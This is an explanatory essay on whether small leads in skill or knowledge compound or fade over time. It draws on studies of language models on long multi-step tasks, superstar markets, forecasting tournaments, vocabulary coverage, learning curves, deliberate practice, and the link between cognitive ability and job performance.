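Skill can also have large effects without reinvestment when a job has many steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. A person who gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row. Raising accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9 percent, increases that to about 693, so the person can complete jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

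| Accuracy per step | Chain length with even odds | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | about 69 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on language models. The study gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. On every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, so it needed neither outside knowledge nor a plan of its own. In the two model families compared, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best model's accuracy fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. But larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, a difference that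 a single-turn test would have almost entirely missed.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted different numbers of wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and making the models larger didn't fix this. Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't have the problem.

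Sinha and colleagues then measured the longest sum that leading models could complete in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, their per-step accuracies would be about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.8 percent, respectively. These step counts are from 2025, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes continued fast progress since then.

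Adding numbers is an artificial task, and the scoring treated any mistake as final. In real work, mistakes can be corrected, but one may cause others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks, therefore treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law.

On more realistic tasks, models have done both better and worse than they would if each step succeeded or failed independently. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software requests. Excluding chains that no model completed, the success rate on the longest chains was 74 percent, whereas the models' success rates on the separate parts predicted 41 percent. Part of the difference arises because the grading checked only the end of each chain and the earlier parts on which the end depended. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the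 model Qwen3 30B completed 76 percent of short tasks but only 22 percent of tasks about four times as long, where independence predicts 33 percent. One explanation is that models tend to persist in their mistakes.

Researchers also disagree about how the risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that the risk is the same for each minute the task would take a human. He withdrew the suggestion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because success rates on long tasks fell more slowly than a constant risk implies, and human success rates fell more slowly still. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that success rates across tasks of different lengths can't show whether the risk declines within a task. If every task has a constant risk but some tasks are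 riskier than others, the combined data will look as if the risk declines. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. Zhao's analysis of such attempts found no clear evidence of a declining risk in any model, but it relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data.

Checking their work is an easy way for people to complete longer chains of steps correctly. If someone who gets 99 percent of steps right catches and fixes nine errors in ten, about 99.9 percent of the steps end up correct. A less reliable worker with a good checklist can therefore match the accuracy of a more reliable one who doesn't check, though the checking takes time. In jobs where checking is easy, the more reliable worker's advantage is finishing sooner.

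### Whether halving the error rate buys less each time

One forum argument, contrary to Sinha and colleagues, is that each halving of error adds less real capability than the one before. The example is a client who will pay at most $100,000 for an insurance policy that pays out $1 million. If the insurer can only tell that the client has a 10 percent chance of claiming, it expects no profit. If it can pick out clients with a 5 percent chance, it expects $50,000 from each. Halving the risk again adds $25,000, and halving it once more adds $12,500. The insurer can't make more than $100,000 from one client, however good its predictions get.

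The arithmetic is right for a single policy, but the result changes if the insurer sells as many policies as it can while expecting one claim a year. At a 10 percent risk it sells 10 policies and breaks even. At 5 percent it sells 20 and makes $1 million, at 2.5 percent it sells 40 and makes $3 million, and at 1.25 percent it sells 80 and makes $7 million. Each halving of the risk adds twice as much profit as the last, provided that enough such clients exist and no competitor undercuts the price.

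The disagreement is about whether the size of the job can grow as accuracy improves. On a 10-step job, going from 90 to 99 percent accuracy per step raises the success rate from about 35 to 90 percent, and the next tenfold cut in errors raises it only to about 99 percent. The forum argument is right about jobs of fixed size that competent people usually complete anyway, such as an ordinary tax return. Sinha and colleagues are right about work that can become longer or more ambitious as accuracy improves and that one uncaught error would ruin, such as a long proof.

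Even there, a longer task isn't necessarily more valuable. Sinha and colleagues point out that employers often pay people for their time, which suggests that the length of the tasks a system can complete may indicate its economic value. But a proof ten times as long as another may be worth no more, and for many purposes it is worse.

### Small leads and large rewards

In some markets, a small lead in skill can produce a large lead in income. The economist Sherwin Rosen analysed these "superstar" markets in 1981. In them, the best performers can serve very large audiences, and customers prefer them to slightly worse ones.

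Suppose listeners value an evening with one singer at $10.10 and with another at $10. If each singer fills a 200-seat hall, they earn $2,020 and $2,000 a night. Now suppose both sell recordings that cost nothing to copy, to a million listeners who each want only one recording. The weaker singer can cut the price almost to zero, but the better singer can still charge 10 cents more and sell to everyone. The better singer earns about $100,000 and the weaker one almost nothing, though the difference in quality is still 1 percent.

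In such a market, income depends much more on being ahead than on how far ahead someone is. The fast learner in the fixed field never loses first place, so they could keep nearly all the rewards long after the gap in mastery becomes trivial. A large and lasting lead in income is therefore weak evidence of a large lead in skill.

Chance makes first place less secure. If each competitor's performance varies from day to day with a standard deviation as large as the gap between their averages, the better one wins 76 percent of contests. If the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size and the daily variation stays the same, the better one wins only 53 percent. As competitors converge in skill, the prizes therefore become more evenly distributed, unless an early win brings fame or resources that help in later contests.

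Research has some of the same features. Open problems are ones that other able people have failed to solve, so a slight advantage may let someone solve several that nobody else could. Credit also goes to whoever finishes first. If a rival would have published the same result a month later, a huge difference in fame reflects a small difference in ability, and the winner's work gave science the result only a month sooner.

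### Copying

Rivals can copy discoveries as well as make their own. Nelson and Phelps noted that innovators give imitators an example to follow, as the educated farmers did for their neighbours. Suppose the slow learner in the moving field keeps studying at a rate of 0.1 and also copies the fast learner, closing the distance between them at a rate of 0.2 a year. The slow learner then settles at 58 percent instead of 50, which cuts the fast learner's permanent lead from 17 points to 8. If copying is five times as fast, the lead falls to 3 points. The lead never disappears in this model because there is always something new that the copier hasn't picked up yet.

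Copying can also make the knowledge less profitable. Kelly observed that when the odds on an outcome are too generous, people bet on it repeatedly, and the extra betting makes the odds worse. He thought the same probably happens in stock market speculation, where trading strategies can lose their profits as more people adopt them.

Knowledge is easier to copy than the ability to apply it reliably. Anyone can reuse a published design or a rule of thumb, but someone who has learned what an expert does may still be unable to do it reliably. When Sinha and colleagues gave language models the complete plan and all the knowledge they needed, some models could still carry out far longer tasks than others.

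The leader also keeps its earlier gains after rivals copy it. Suppose one of Kelly's gamblers is right 60 percent of the time for 100 bets, a rival is right 55 percent of the time, and both start with the same capital. If both stake Kelly's share and win the expected number of bets, the leader ends up with about 4.5 times as much money as the rival. If their tips then become equally good, the leader loses its advantage in knowledge but stays about 4.5 times as rich, as long as both stake the same share of their capital and win equally often.

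## Experiments and contests that add information to judgement

The decision-makers in these models weigh every signal correctly, but real people can misjudge what a fact means and how much it should count. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied this by giving people facts about a case in stages and asking them after each stage for a judgement and how confident they are in it.

### More facts and more confidence

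In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, from psychology students to practising clinicians, the life history of a fairly ordinary man. They read it in four parts, and after each part they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Each had five options, so guessing would get 20 percent right.

Slovic's 1973 talk *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* described a similar experiment with eight expert handicappers, people who predict the results of horse races. From a list of 88 facts about a horse's record, such as its jockey's results and the number of days since its last race, each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most like to have. According to the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter written for intelligence analysts, they then ranked the top five horses in 40 past races using each of these sets of facts,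 with nothing to identify the horses.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reported three more studies. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes one in which college football experts predicted games between unnamed teams, starting with 6 performance statistics for each team and ending with 30. Collins's *Additional information* gives the share of winners the handicappers picked in fields of ten horses, where guessing would get 10 percent right.

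| Experiment | Information | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskamp | First part of the life history, then all four | 26%, then 28% | 33%, then 53% |
| Slovic | 5 facts per horse, then 40 | 17%, then 17% | 19%, then over 30% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 6 statistics per team, then 30 | 63%, then 67% | 68%, then 79% |

In each experiment, confidence rose much more than accuracy. The football experts' error rate fell only from 37 to 33 percent when they had five times as many statistics. Even a gain that small could matter where successes compound. A gambler who could bet at even money and staked the Kelly fraction of their capital would see it grow about 1.7 times as fast if they were right 67 percent of the time rather than 63.

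The handicappers' average accuracy stayed flat as they got more facts, but three got worse, two got better and three stayed about the same. These differences mean little, because 17 percent of 40 races is about seven winners, and one or two changed picks could move a handicapper from one group to another. The rise in confidence is more convincing because it occurred in all eight.

*Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) also quotes the talk's finding that when the handicappers judged the same race twice, their two rankings often differed, and differed more when there were more facts to consider. This may explain why accuracy stayed the same. The extra facts could have helped slightly while the added inconsistency cancelled the gain.

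More knowledge can even make judgement worse. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the halftime score, and told half of them which teams were playing. Fans who knew the names were more confident but less accurate, because they gave less weight to the statistics. This was partly because they tended to back familiar teams against the odds. In a version with real bets, the fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped.

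This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information can't hurt an ideal reasoner, who would have ignored the names if they were useless. But it means the theorem is a poor guide to what people gain from one more fact.

### Whether the limit lies in the judge

When extra facts don't make a judge more accurate, the facts may add no information about the result, or the judge may be unable to use what they add. Training a statistical model on the same facts can help to separate these explanations. If the model improves where people don't, the limit lies at least partly in the people.

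Benter (1994) reported that a computer model of horse races can work in practice. The model estimates from past results how much weight to give each fact, so its builder needs no special skill at handicapping. The builder can also test it on races that weren't used to fit it. Benter's races and data differed from Slovic's, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but Benter's suggests that racing records contain more information than an expert gets by looking through them.

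Experts also use fewer facts than they think. The CIA chapter describes a study in which stock analysts predicted the long-term price gains of 50 shares and then explained how they had weighed each piece of information. A simple formula fitted to their predictions described their weighting more accurately than their own explanations did. Studies in several fields found the same, and typically a few major factors drove most of the judgement, so a handicapper with 40 facts may still be relying on five.

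Which explanation is right matters a great deal for whether advantages last. If the extra facts add nothing useful, nobody can gain from them, but if they are only hard to combine, a person who can combine more of them keeps an advantage even after slower learners have learned the same facts. The visitor with fifteen slots in working memory might do better with 40 items than with five. The experiments can't settle this because they compared amounts of information, not people of different ability.

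These experiments are also weak evidence about the value of years of learning. They give the judge more facts about a particular case without changing his understanding of the domain, whereas a career mostly adds knowledge of how to read cases. The handicappers had already learned which five facts they wanted. Twenty years of study could have been very valuable, but this experiment would show that value only in their ability to judge a race from five facts. Each man also received his preferred facts first, so the later ones were likely to add less.

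Measuring the value of what the handicappers had learned would require giving the same five facts to novices or following people as they learn. Long experience may not teach people much, however. The CIA chapter points out that people improve their judgement only if they regularly find out how accurate they were and can connect the result to their reasons. Handicappers get some of this feedback after every race, but intelligence analysts seldom do.

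### A contest with 12,942 variables

A much larger test used statistical models instead of human judges. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, drew on a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. They gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from interviews, tests and home visits up to the child's ninth birthday. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They saw the outcomes for half of the families, built their models on those, and predicted the outcomes for the rest.

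The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams. They scored them on a scale where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For grades, the best entry's typical error was only about a tenth smaller than the error from predicting the average.

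The organisers also ran a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

Four well-chosen facts provided most of what anyone could extract from nearly 13,000. This is the clearest case of core knowledge in these studies, but two things limit what it shows. The organisers had removed genetic and geographic data to protect privacy, and a low score doesn't always mean a useless prediction. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that scores for yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare when some outcomes are much rarer than others, and only 6 percent of the families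 used to build the models had faced eviction.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model correctly identifies a tenth of families as having a 24 percent risk of eviction and the rest as having a 4 percent risk. Its score would be only about 0.06, yet a charity that could afford to help one family in ten would reach four times as many of those facing eviction by using the model as by choosing at random.

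### Noise that no learner can remove

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, tried to find out why the predictions of grades had failed. They split the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error, or *irreducible noise*, comes from differences in outcome between people who look identical in the available data. If two such children have grade averages of 2.5 and 3.5, the best prediction for both is 3.0, and it misses each by half a point. Using those data more skillfully cannot improve on it. Learning error is the gap between the actual prediction and the best possible one.

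The researchers interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the most accurate model predicted. Some of the reasons were events that happened after the last measurement. One girl's father died and her mother became depressed. A boy called Charles (a pseudonym) attended an online school from the basement for a term, played video games and reported a grade average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

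Other reasons had existed earlier, but the survey had missed them or measured them crudely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, which concealed fights and calls to the police. The interviews found no small set of missing variables that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

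Learning error probably contributed too. The teams could learn from the grades of only 2,121 children, but even if every variable were yes-or-no, 12,942 of them could combine in 2^12,942 ways. Extra facts about each family are hard to use without many more families, so the small gain over four variables doesn't prove that the other 12,938 were worthless.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to drawing general conclusions about what is predictable. Error that can't be removed with one dataset may disappear with a better one, and some recent work with administrative records and children's essays has predicted outcomes more accurately. They accept that some randomness may remain whatever anyone measures, but nobody can tell how much, or therefore how close today's predictions are to the limit.

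When forecasters share the same data, irreducible noise makes the better forecaster's lead look smaller. Suppose noise adds 80 units of error to everyone's forecasts, while one forecaster adds 10 units of avoidable learning error and a rival adds 20. The better forecaster has half as much avoidable error but only 10% less total error, 90 units against 100. A forecaster with a new source of data may get below that floor of 80 and do much better than equally clever rivals. That lead lasts until the rivals get the same source.

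### What better measurement buys in a chaotic system

Salganik and colleagues suggest that research on the weather may help explain why lives are hard to predict. The weather is *chaotic*, which means that tiny differences in its present state grow into large ones. In the simplest model, a forecaster's initial error keeps doubling at a steady rate until the forecast is useless:

length of useful forecast = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

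If errors double every two days, an initial error one-tenth of the tolerable size allows a forecast of 6.6 days. An error one-hundredth of the tolerable size allows 13.3 days, and one-thousandth allows 19.9. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds 6.6 days, because an error takes about 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. If each tenfold improvement also costs ten times as much as the last, each extra day of forecast becomes far more expensive.

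Whether the returns diminish depends again on the units, because they diminish per dollar but stay constant per tenfold gain in precision. A forecaster who always measures ten times as precisely as a rival stays 6.6 days ahead, however good both become. By contrast, when two people collect repeated signals about one fixed question, the lead in accuracy between them shrinks towards zero.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features of the atmosphere, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less time than the one before, and detailed forecasts may have a limit of two or three weeks, however good the instruments are.

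### Political forecasters

Political forecasts provide evidence both for and against the value of further knowledge. From the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-informed people from outside it. Simple rules that extended recent trends did better than both. But the experts easily beat undergraduates who had read only a brief summary of each subject.

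Tetlock concluded that the predictive returns to knowledge diminish quickly. Some familiarity with world affairs brought a large gain, but specialist knowledge added little. This is close to what one would expect from the 2012 argument.

Later forecasting tournaments, which the US intelligence community funded from 2011, found a stronger link between accuracy and both knowledge and ability. In the 2015 paper *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues analysed 743 volunteers who had answered up to 199 questions over two years, such as whether a government would fall by a given date. Scores on reasoning tests and on a test of political knowledge each had a correlation of about 0.2 with accuracy, which is only about 4 percent of the variance. But the volunteers were an educated group who had persisted with a demanding hobby, and a narrower range of ability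 tends to lower the correlation.

Accuracy correlated much more strongly with how often people updated their forecasts, at about 0.5. Frequent updaters kept taking in new information and, unlike Slovic's handicappers, seem to have become more accurate as a result. They could decide what to look for, they had weeks or months to think, and they saw their scores as questions closed. Part of the correlation arises because people who return to a question later know more of the news, a benefit that slower learners can also get through effort.

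The time horizon may explain some of the difference from Tetlock's earlier results. Many of the earlier forecasts looked several years ahead, while most tournament questions closed within months. If political events are at all like the weather, knowledge should help more in predicting the near future than the distant future.

The tournaments also tested whether a lead lasts. After the first year, the organisers put the most accurate 2 percent of forecasters, about 60 people, in teams together. If luck had produced their scores, they should have fallen back towards the average. Instead, they stayed ahead the following year, and the gap widened. Working with other excellent forecasters probably explains some of the widening, so we can't tell how far ahead each of them would have stayed alone. The result also covers only a few years, but all the forecasters faced the same questions and could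 read the same news.

### How much of a language is core

Vocabulary is one of the few kinds of knowledge where researchers can count how much belongs to the core. The linguist Paul Nation did this for English in 2006, in *How Large a Vocabulary Is Needed for Reading and Listening?* He counted *word families*, which group a word with its close relatives, such as "help", "helped" and "helpful", and ranked them by frequency.

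| Word families, most common first | Share of all the words in written texts |
|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 78–81% |
| Second 1,000 | 8–9% |
| Third 1,000 | 3–5% |
| Fourth and fifth 1,000 together | about 3% |
| Sixth to ninth 1,000 together | about 2% |

Names make up most of the rest. A reader who knows 2,000 word families and recognises the names can therefore understand about 90 percent of the words. Reaching 98 percent takes 8,000 or 9,000 families. The ninth thousand families add well under a hundredth as much coverage as the first thousand.

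In *The Percentage of Words Known in a Text and Reading Comprehension* (2011), Norbert Schmitt, Xiangying Jiang and William Grabe tested 661 learners of English from eight countries. The learners marked which words from two texts they knew, then read the texts and answered questions about them. Those who knew 90 percent of the words scored about 50 percent on comprehension, and those who knew all of them scored about 75 percent. Between these levels, comprehension rose roughly in a straight line, with no point at which knowing more words stopped helping.

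This resembles the earlier problem of long chains of steps. If unknown words fell at random, a reader who knows 90 percent of words would know every word in only 12 percent of twenty-word sentences, compared with 67 percent for a reader who knows 98 percent. The core vocabulary covers most words, but most sentences still contain a word the reader doesn't know, and it is often the word the sentence is about.

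Returns per word family still diminish. Schmitt and colleagues found that comprehension rises by about 2.5 points for each extra percentage point of coverage. At that rate, the third thousand word families would add about 10 points, while the sixth through ninth thousand together would add only about 5. A person who learns words quickly would keep a lead in comprehension until rivals learned those rarer words, which could take many years.

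Learners with large vocabularies have usually also read more and know more grammar, so vocabulary may not be the only reason they understand more of what they read. In an experiment from 2000, Marcella Hu and Nation avoided much of this problem by replacing some of the words in a story with nonsense words and giving different versions to different learners. When one word in five was nonsense, none of the learners understood the story adequately. When one word in twenty was nonsense, some did, but most did not.

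## Studies of practice, ability and job experience

A large vocabulary and most professional skills take years to build, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show whether fast learners keep their lead that long. Psychologists have tried to find out by comparing experts with novices, recording how people improve with practice, and testing workers with different amounts of experience in the same job.

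### What experts have that novices lack

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The positions came from real games and each had about 25 pieces. After one look, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

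So the master didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces such as a castled king behind its pawns, and that each chunk takes up only one place in working memory. Readers do the same when they take in "elephant" as one word instead of eight letters. Simon estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. Players in later studies recalled more than chunks alone could explain, according to *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*, and researchers added *templates* to the theory, more complex patterns stored in long-term memory.

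Learning chunks can make up for a smaller working memory, which supports the case for convergence. A master with seven places in working memory, each holding a chunk of four pieces, can keep track of 28 pieces, while the visitor with fifteen places and no chunks can keep track of 15. But if the visitor learned the same chunks, the visitor would again have the advantage, keeping track of 60 pieces, about twice as many as the master.

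### The learning curve

People usually improve quickly when they start practising and more slowly later. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described this with a power law, which *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* gives as

Y = aX^(−b)

In the power law of practice, Y = aX^(−b), Y is the error rate or the time a task takes, X is the number of earlier attempts, a reflects the difficulty of the skill, and b is the learning rate. Each doubling of practice cuts Y by the same percentage, about 20 percent if b is 0.32. Going from 10,000 attempts to 20,000 therefore brings the same percentage gain as going from 100 to 200.

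The rival description is an exponential curve, in which each attempt closes a constant share of the remaining gap, as in the earlier model of catching up in a fixed field. In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and D. J. K. Mewhort found that exponential curves usually fit individual learners better, and that the power law comes from averaging learners together. The average improves fast while the quick learners are improving, then slows down because only the slow learners still have much to gain, so it can follow a power law even if no individual learner does.

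Averages can also mislead because some people stop practising. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a study of Chinese classrooms, pupils named or matched pitches correctly 65.6 percent of the time on their first attempt at a pitch, 70.4 percent on the fifth and 72.7 percent on the thirtieth. But pupils made thirty attempts in only 11.8 percent of cases, so the last figure reflects only the minority who kept practising.

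How long a lead lasts depends heavily on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose two people start with the same error rate, but one has twice the learning rate. If both follow exponential curves towards the same ceiling, the slow learner needs twice as many attempts to reach any level. If they follow power laws instead, with exponents b of 0.4 and 0.2, the slow learner needs a million attempts to match what the fast learner achieves in a thousand. The evidence for exponential curves therefore favours convergence, at least for the fairly simple tasks that psychologists usually study. But a profession consists of many skills, and someone who has levelled off at one can start on another.

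### How much practice explains

Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer argued in 1993 that *deliberate practice* largely explains who becomes an expert. Deliberate practice is work designed to improve particular weaknesses, usually with a teacher's guidance and quick feedback. The researchers asked violin students at a Berlin music academy how much they had practised alone at each age. By 18, the ten best students had practised for an average of about 7,400 hours, ten good students for about 5,300, and ten who were training to be music teachers for about 3,400. Ericsson and his colleagues thought inborn differences mattered little, apart from body size and perhaps the temperament needed to practise hard for years.

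In 2014, Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of practice and performance, with about 11,000 participants in total. Practice explained 12 percent of the variance in performance overall, but the share differed greatly between domains.

| Domain | Variance in performance explained by practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
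| Professions | under 1% |

A later correction changed these figures by at most about two percentage points. Practice also explained more in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency.

Ericsson replied that many of the 88 studies had counted activities that weren't deliberate practice. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed only the studies that met their criteria and found that practice explained 29 percent of the variance in performance, or 61 percent after correcting for unreliable measurement. Such a correction is reasonable in principle, since people remember their childhood practice badly and random errors weaken a correlation, but its size depends on how unreliable one assumes the measurements to be. Macnamara and Hambrick objected that Ericsson's definition of deliberate practice had changed from paper to paper. When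 Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study in 2019, practice explained about a quarter of the variance, and the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones.

The variance that practice leaves unexplained reflects teaching, starting age, motivation and luck as well as talent. The variance it does explain can't all be credited to practice either, because children who make fast progress may enjoy practising and do more of it. *Expertise* (Bourne, Kole and Healy, 2014) describes practice as building on talent, but neither side's percentages show whether talent still matters among people who have practised equally.

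*Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reviews a study in which 57 pianists played music they had never seen before. Practice explained 45 percent of the variance in performance, and working memory capacity explained a further 7.4 percent. A large working memory seemed to help pianists with thousands of hours of practice about as much as it helped those with little. A study of poker skills among 155 students had a similar result.

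### Whether ability stops mattering at work

Frank Schmidt, John Hunter, Alice Outerbridge and Stephen Goff set out three hypotheses about workers in 1988. Under convergence, less able workers catch up as everyone gains experience. Under divergence, abler workers gain more from each year and the gap widens. Under a constant gap, everyone improves by the same amount. A single equation covers all of them:

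performance = a + b × ability + c × experience + d × ability × experience

A negative d means convergence, a positive d means divergence, and a d of zero means a constant gap. If intelligence is only speed and the job doesn't change, d should eventually be negative.

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether the performance gap between people of higher and lower ability changes with job experience. They studied 1,474 American soldiers who worked as tank crewmen, vehicle repairmen, supply specialists or cooks. The army's entrance test had measured the soldiers' verbal and mathematical ability, and examiners now scored them on *work samples*, which are real tasks from the job. During the first five years of experience, the correlation between ability and work-sample scores stayed between 0.38 and 0.42. Beyond five years, the ability groups' scores seemed to converge. But only one of the twelve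 statistical tests for a changing gap was significant, and it didn't clearly point to convergence. Schmidt and colleagues therefore supported a constant gap for the first five years but drew no firm conclusion about later years.

The US Defense Department later collected hands-on test scores from 10,088 people in 31 military jobs. Hambrick and colleagues calculated the correlation between these scores and ability at different lengths of service.

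| Time in service | People tested | Correlation between ability and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 747 | 0.34 |
| 13 to 24 months | 5,234 | 0.21 |
| 25 to 36 months | 2,338 | 0.19 |
| 37 months or more | 1,769 | 0.22 |

In 1991, Alexandra Wigdor and Bert Green published an earlier analysis of 23 of these jobs that compared average scores instead of correlations. Comparing averages is useful because a correlation measures a lead relative to the overall spread in performance, so it can stay the same while everyone's scores move closer together. The most and least able groups differed by about one standard deviation in the first year and by a little over half of one after that. The least able group never reached the most able group's starting score.

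In the military results, the performance gap between people of higher and lower ability appears to narrow quickly at first, then persist. This would happen if newcomers soon learned a core of routine tasks but ability still helped with some other part of the job.

In *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable* (2024), Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald analysed the 31 jobs separately and combined the results. They found almost no tendency for the effect of ability to change with time in service, and concluded that the data give no evidence of convergence. That conclusion may be slightly too strong. In their 2019 analysis, the term that lets the effect of ability vary with experience explained only 0.05 percent of the variance, but the equation implies that a point of ability improves performance about 28 percent less for someone with twice the typical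 experience than for someone with half the typical experience.

Experience matters a lot too. By the same equation, a soldier who scores 50 percentile points below a colleague with typical experience needs roughly three times as much experience to match that colleague's performance, though the colleague will also have gained experience by then. Riot IQ's *The validity of general cognitive ability predicting job-specific performance is stable*, a testing company's note on the 2024 analysis, adds that time in service predicted performance better than ability did in many Navy and Air Force jobs.

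Civilian data cover later stages of people's careers. In 1986, Michael McDaniel analysed supervisors' performance ratings of 16,058 American workers. The correlation between ability and ratings fell somewhat with experience but was still 0.20 among people with more than ten years in the job. A later analysis of the same data found that the correlation fell with experience in simple jobs, as we would expect from Nelson and Phelps's model of a changing field. But it rose slightly in jobs that require a tolerance for repetition, which doesn't fit the model.

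These figures come from the last century, and ability may matter less in today's jobs. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation between ability and job performance was 0.16, or 0.22 after correction for flaws in measurement and sampling. Schmidt and Hunter's much-cited estimate from 1998 was 0.51. At 0.22, ability explains about 5 percent of the variance in job performance, so even a permanent advantage in ability would make only a modest difference for most workers.

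### Who is left to compare

*Range restriction* occurs when a study includes only a narrow slice of the people it is about. Suppose ability and performance correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, and a profession admits only the ablest tenth. Within the profession the correlation falls to about 0.23, and ability explains 5 percent of the variance in performance instead of 25. Each extra point of ability still adds as much to performance as it does in the whole population. Ability explains less of the variance because members of the profession differ less in ability but just as much in everything else.

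Researchers can correct for this if they know how varied the original applicants were. The correction raised the typical correlation in Wigdor and Green's military data from 0.26 to 0.38. But they can easily correct too much, and Sackett and other colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had done so. They estimated the correlation from the older studies at 0.31 rather than 0.51.

Drop-out can narrow the gap between able and less able workers even when the less able have not caught up. Suppose able workers average 60 points on a job test and less able workers average 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and everyone who scores below 45 leaves. The able workers who stay average 61.4 and the less able ones 55.1. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to about 6, though no one has learned anything. The gap in the military data shrank by a similar amount after the first year,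 and those data compared different people at each stage of service instead of following the same people. If the best of the able soldiers also left for better-paid work, the gap would shrink further. Drop-out can therefore explain the early narrowing more easily than the gap that remains after several years.

Studies of experts in other fields often have these problems and very few participants. Hambrick and colleagues listed fifteen studies that could show whether ability matters less for experts than for novices. Three found that it does, ten found no such difference and two were unclear. But one of the ten compared 27 dental students with 12 trainee surgeons and 8 senior ones, and a study that small could easily miss a large difference.

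A famous study of horse-race handicappers shows how little we can conclude from such samples. Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker reported in 1986 that 14 experts had an average IQ of 101, almost the same as that of 16 non-experts. Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry reanalysed the data and found that the experts with higher IQs tended to pick more winners, but with only 14 people, the correlation of 0.35 could easily be chance.

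One of the three studies that did find a difference is an example of knowledge replacing ability. Hambrick and others asked 67 people with varied experience of geology to map the bedrock of an area from the rocks visible at the surface. Skill at mental rotation and similar tasks made the maps more accurate, but only among people who knew less geology.

### Ability and chess skill

Chess has an unusually good measure of skill. Players gain or lose rating points depending on their results and the strength of their opponents. Beginners have about 1,000 points, average club players about 1,600, grandmasters at least 2,500 and the best player in the world about 2,850, according to ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*

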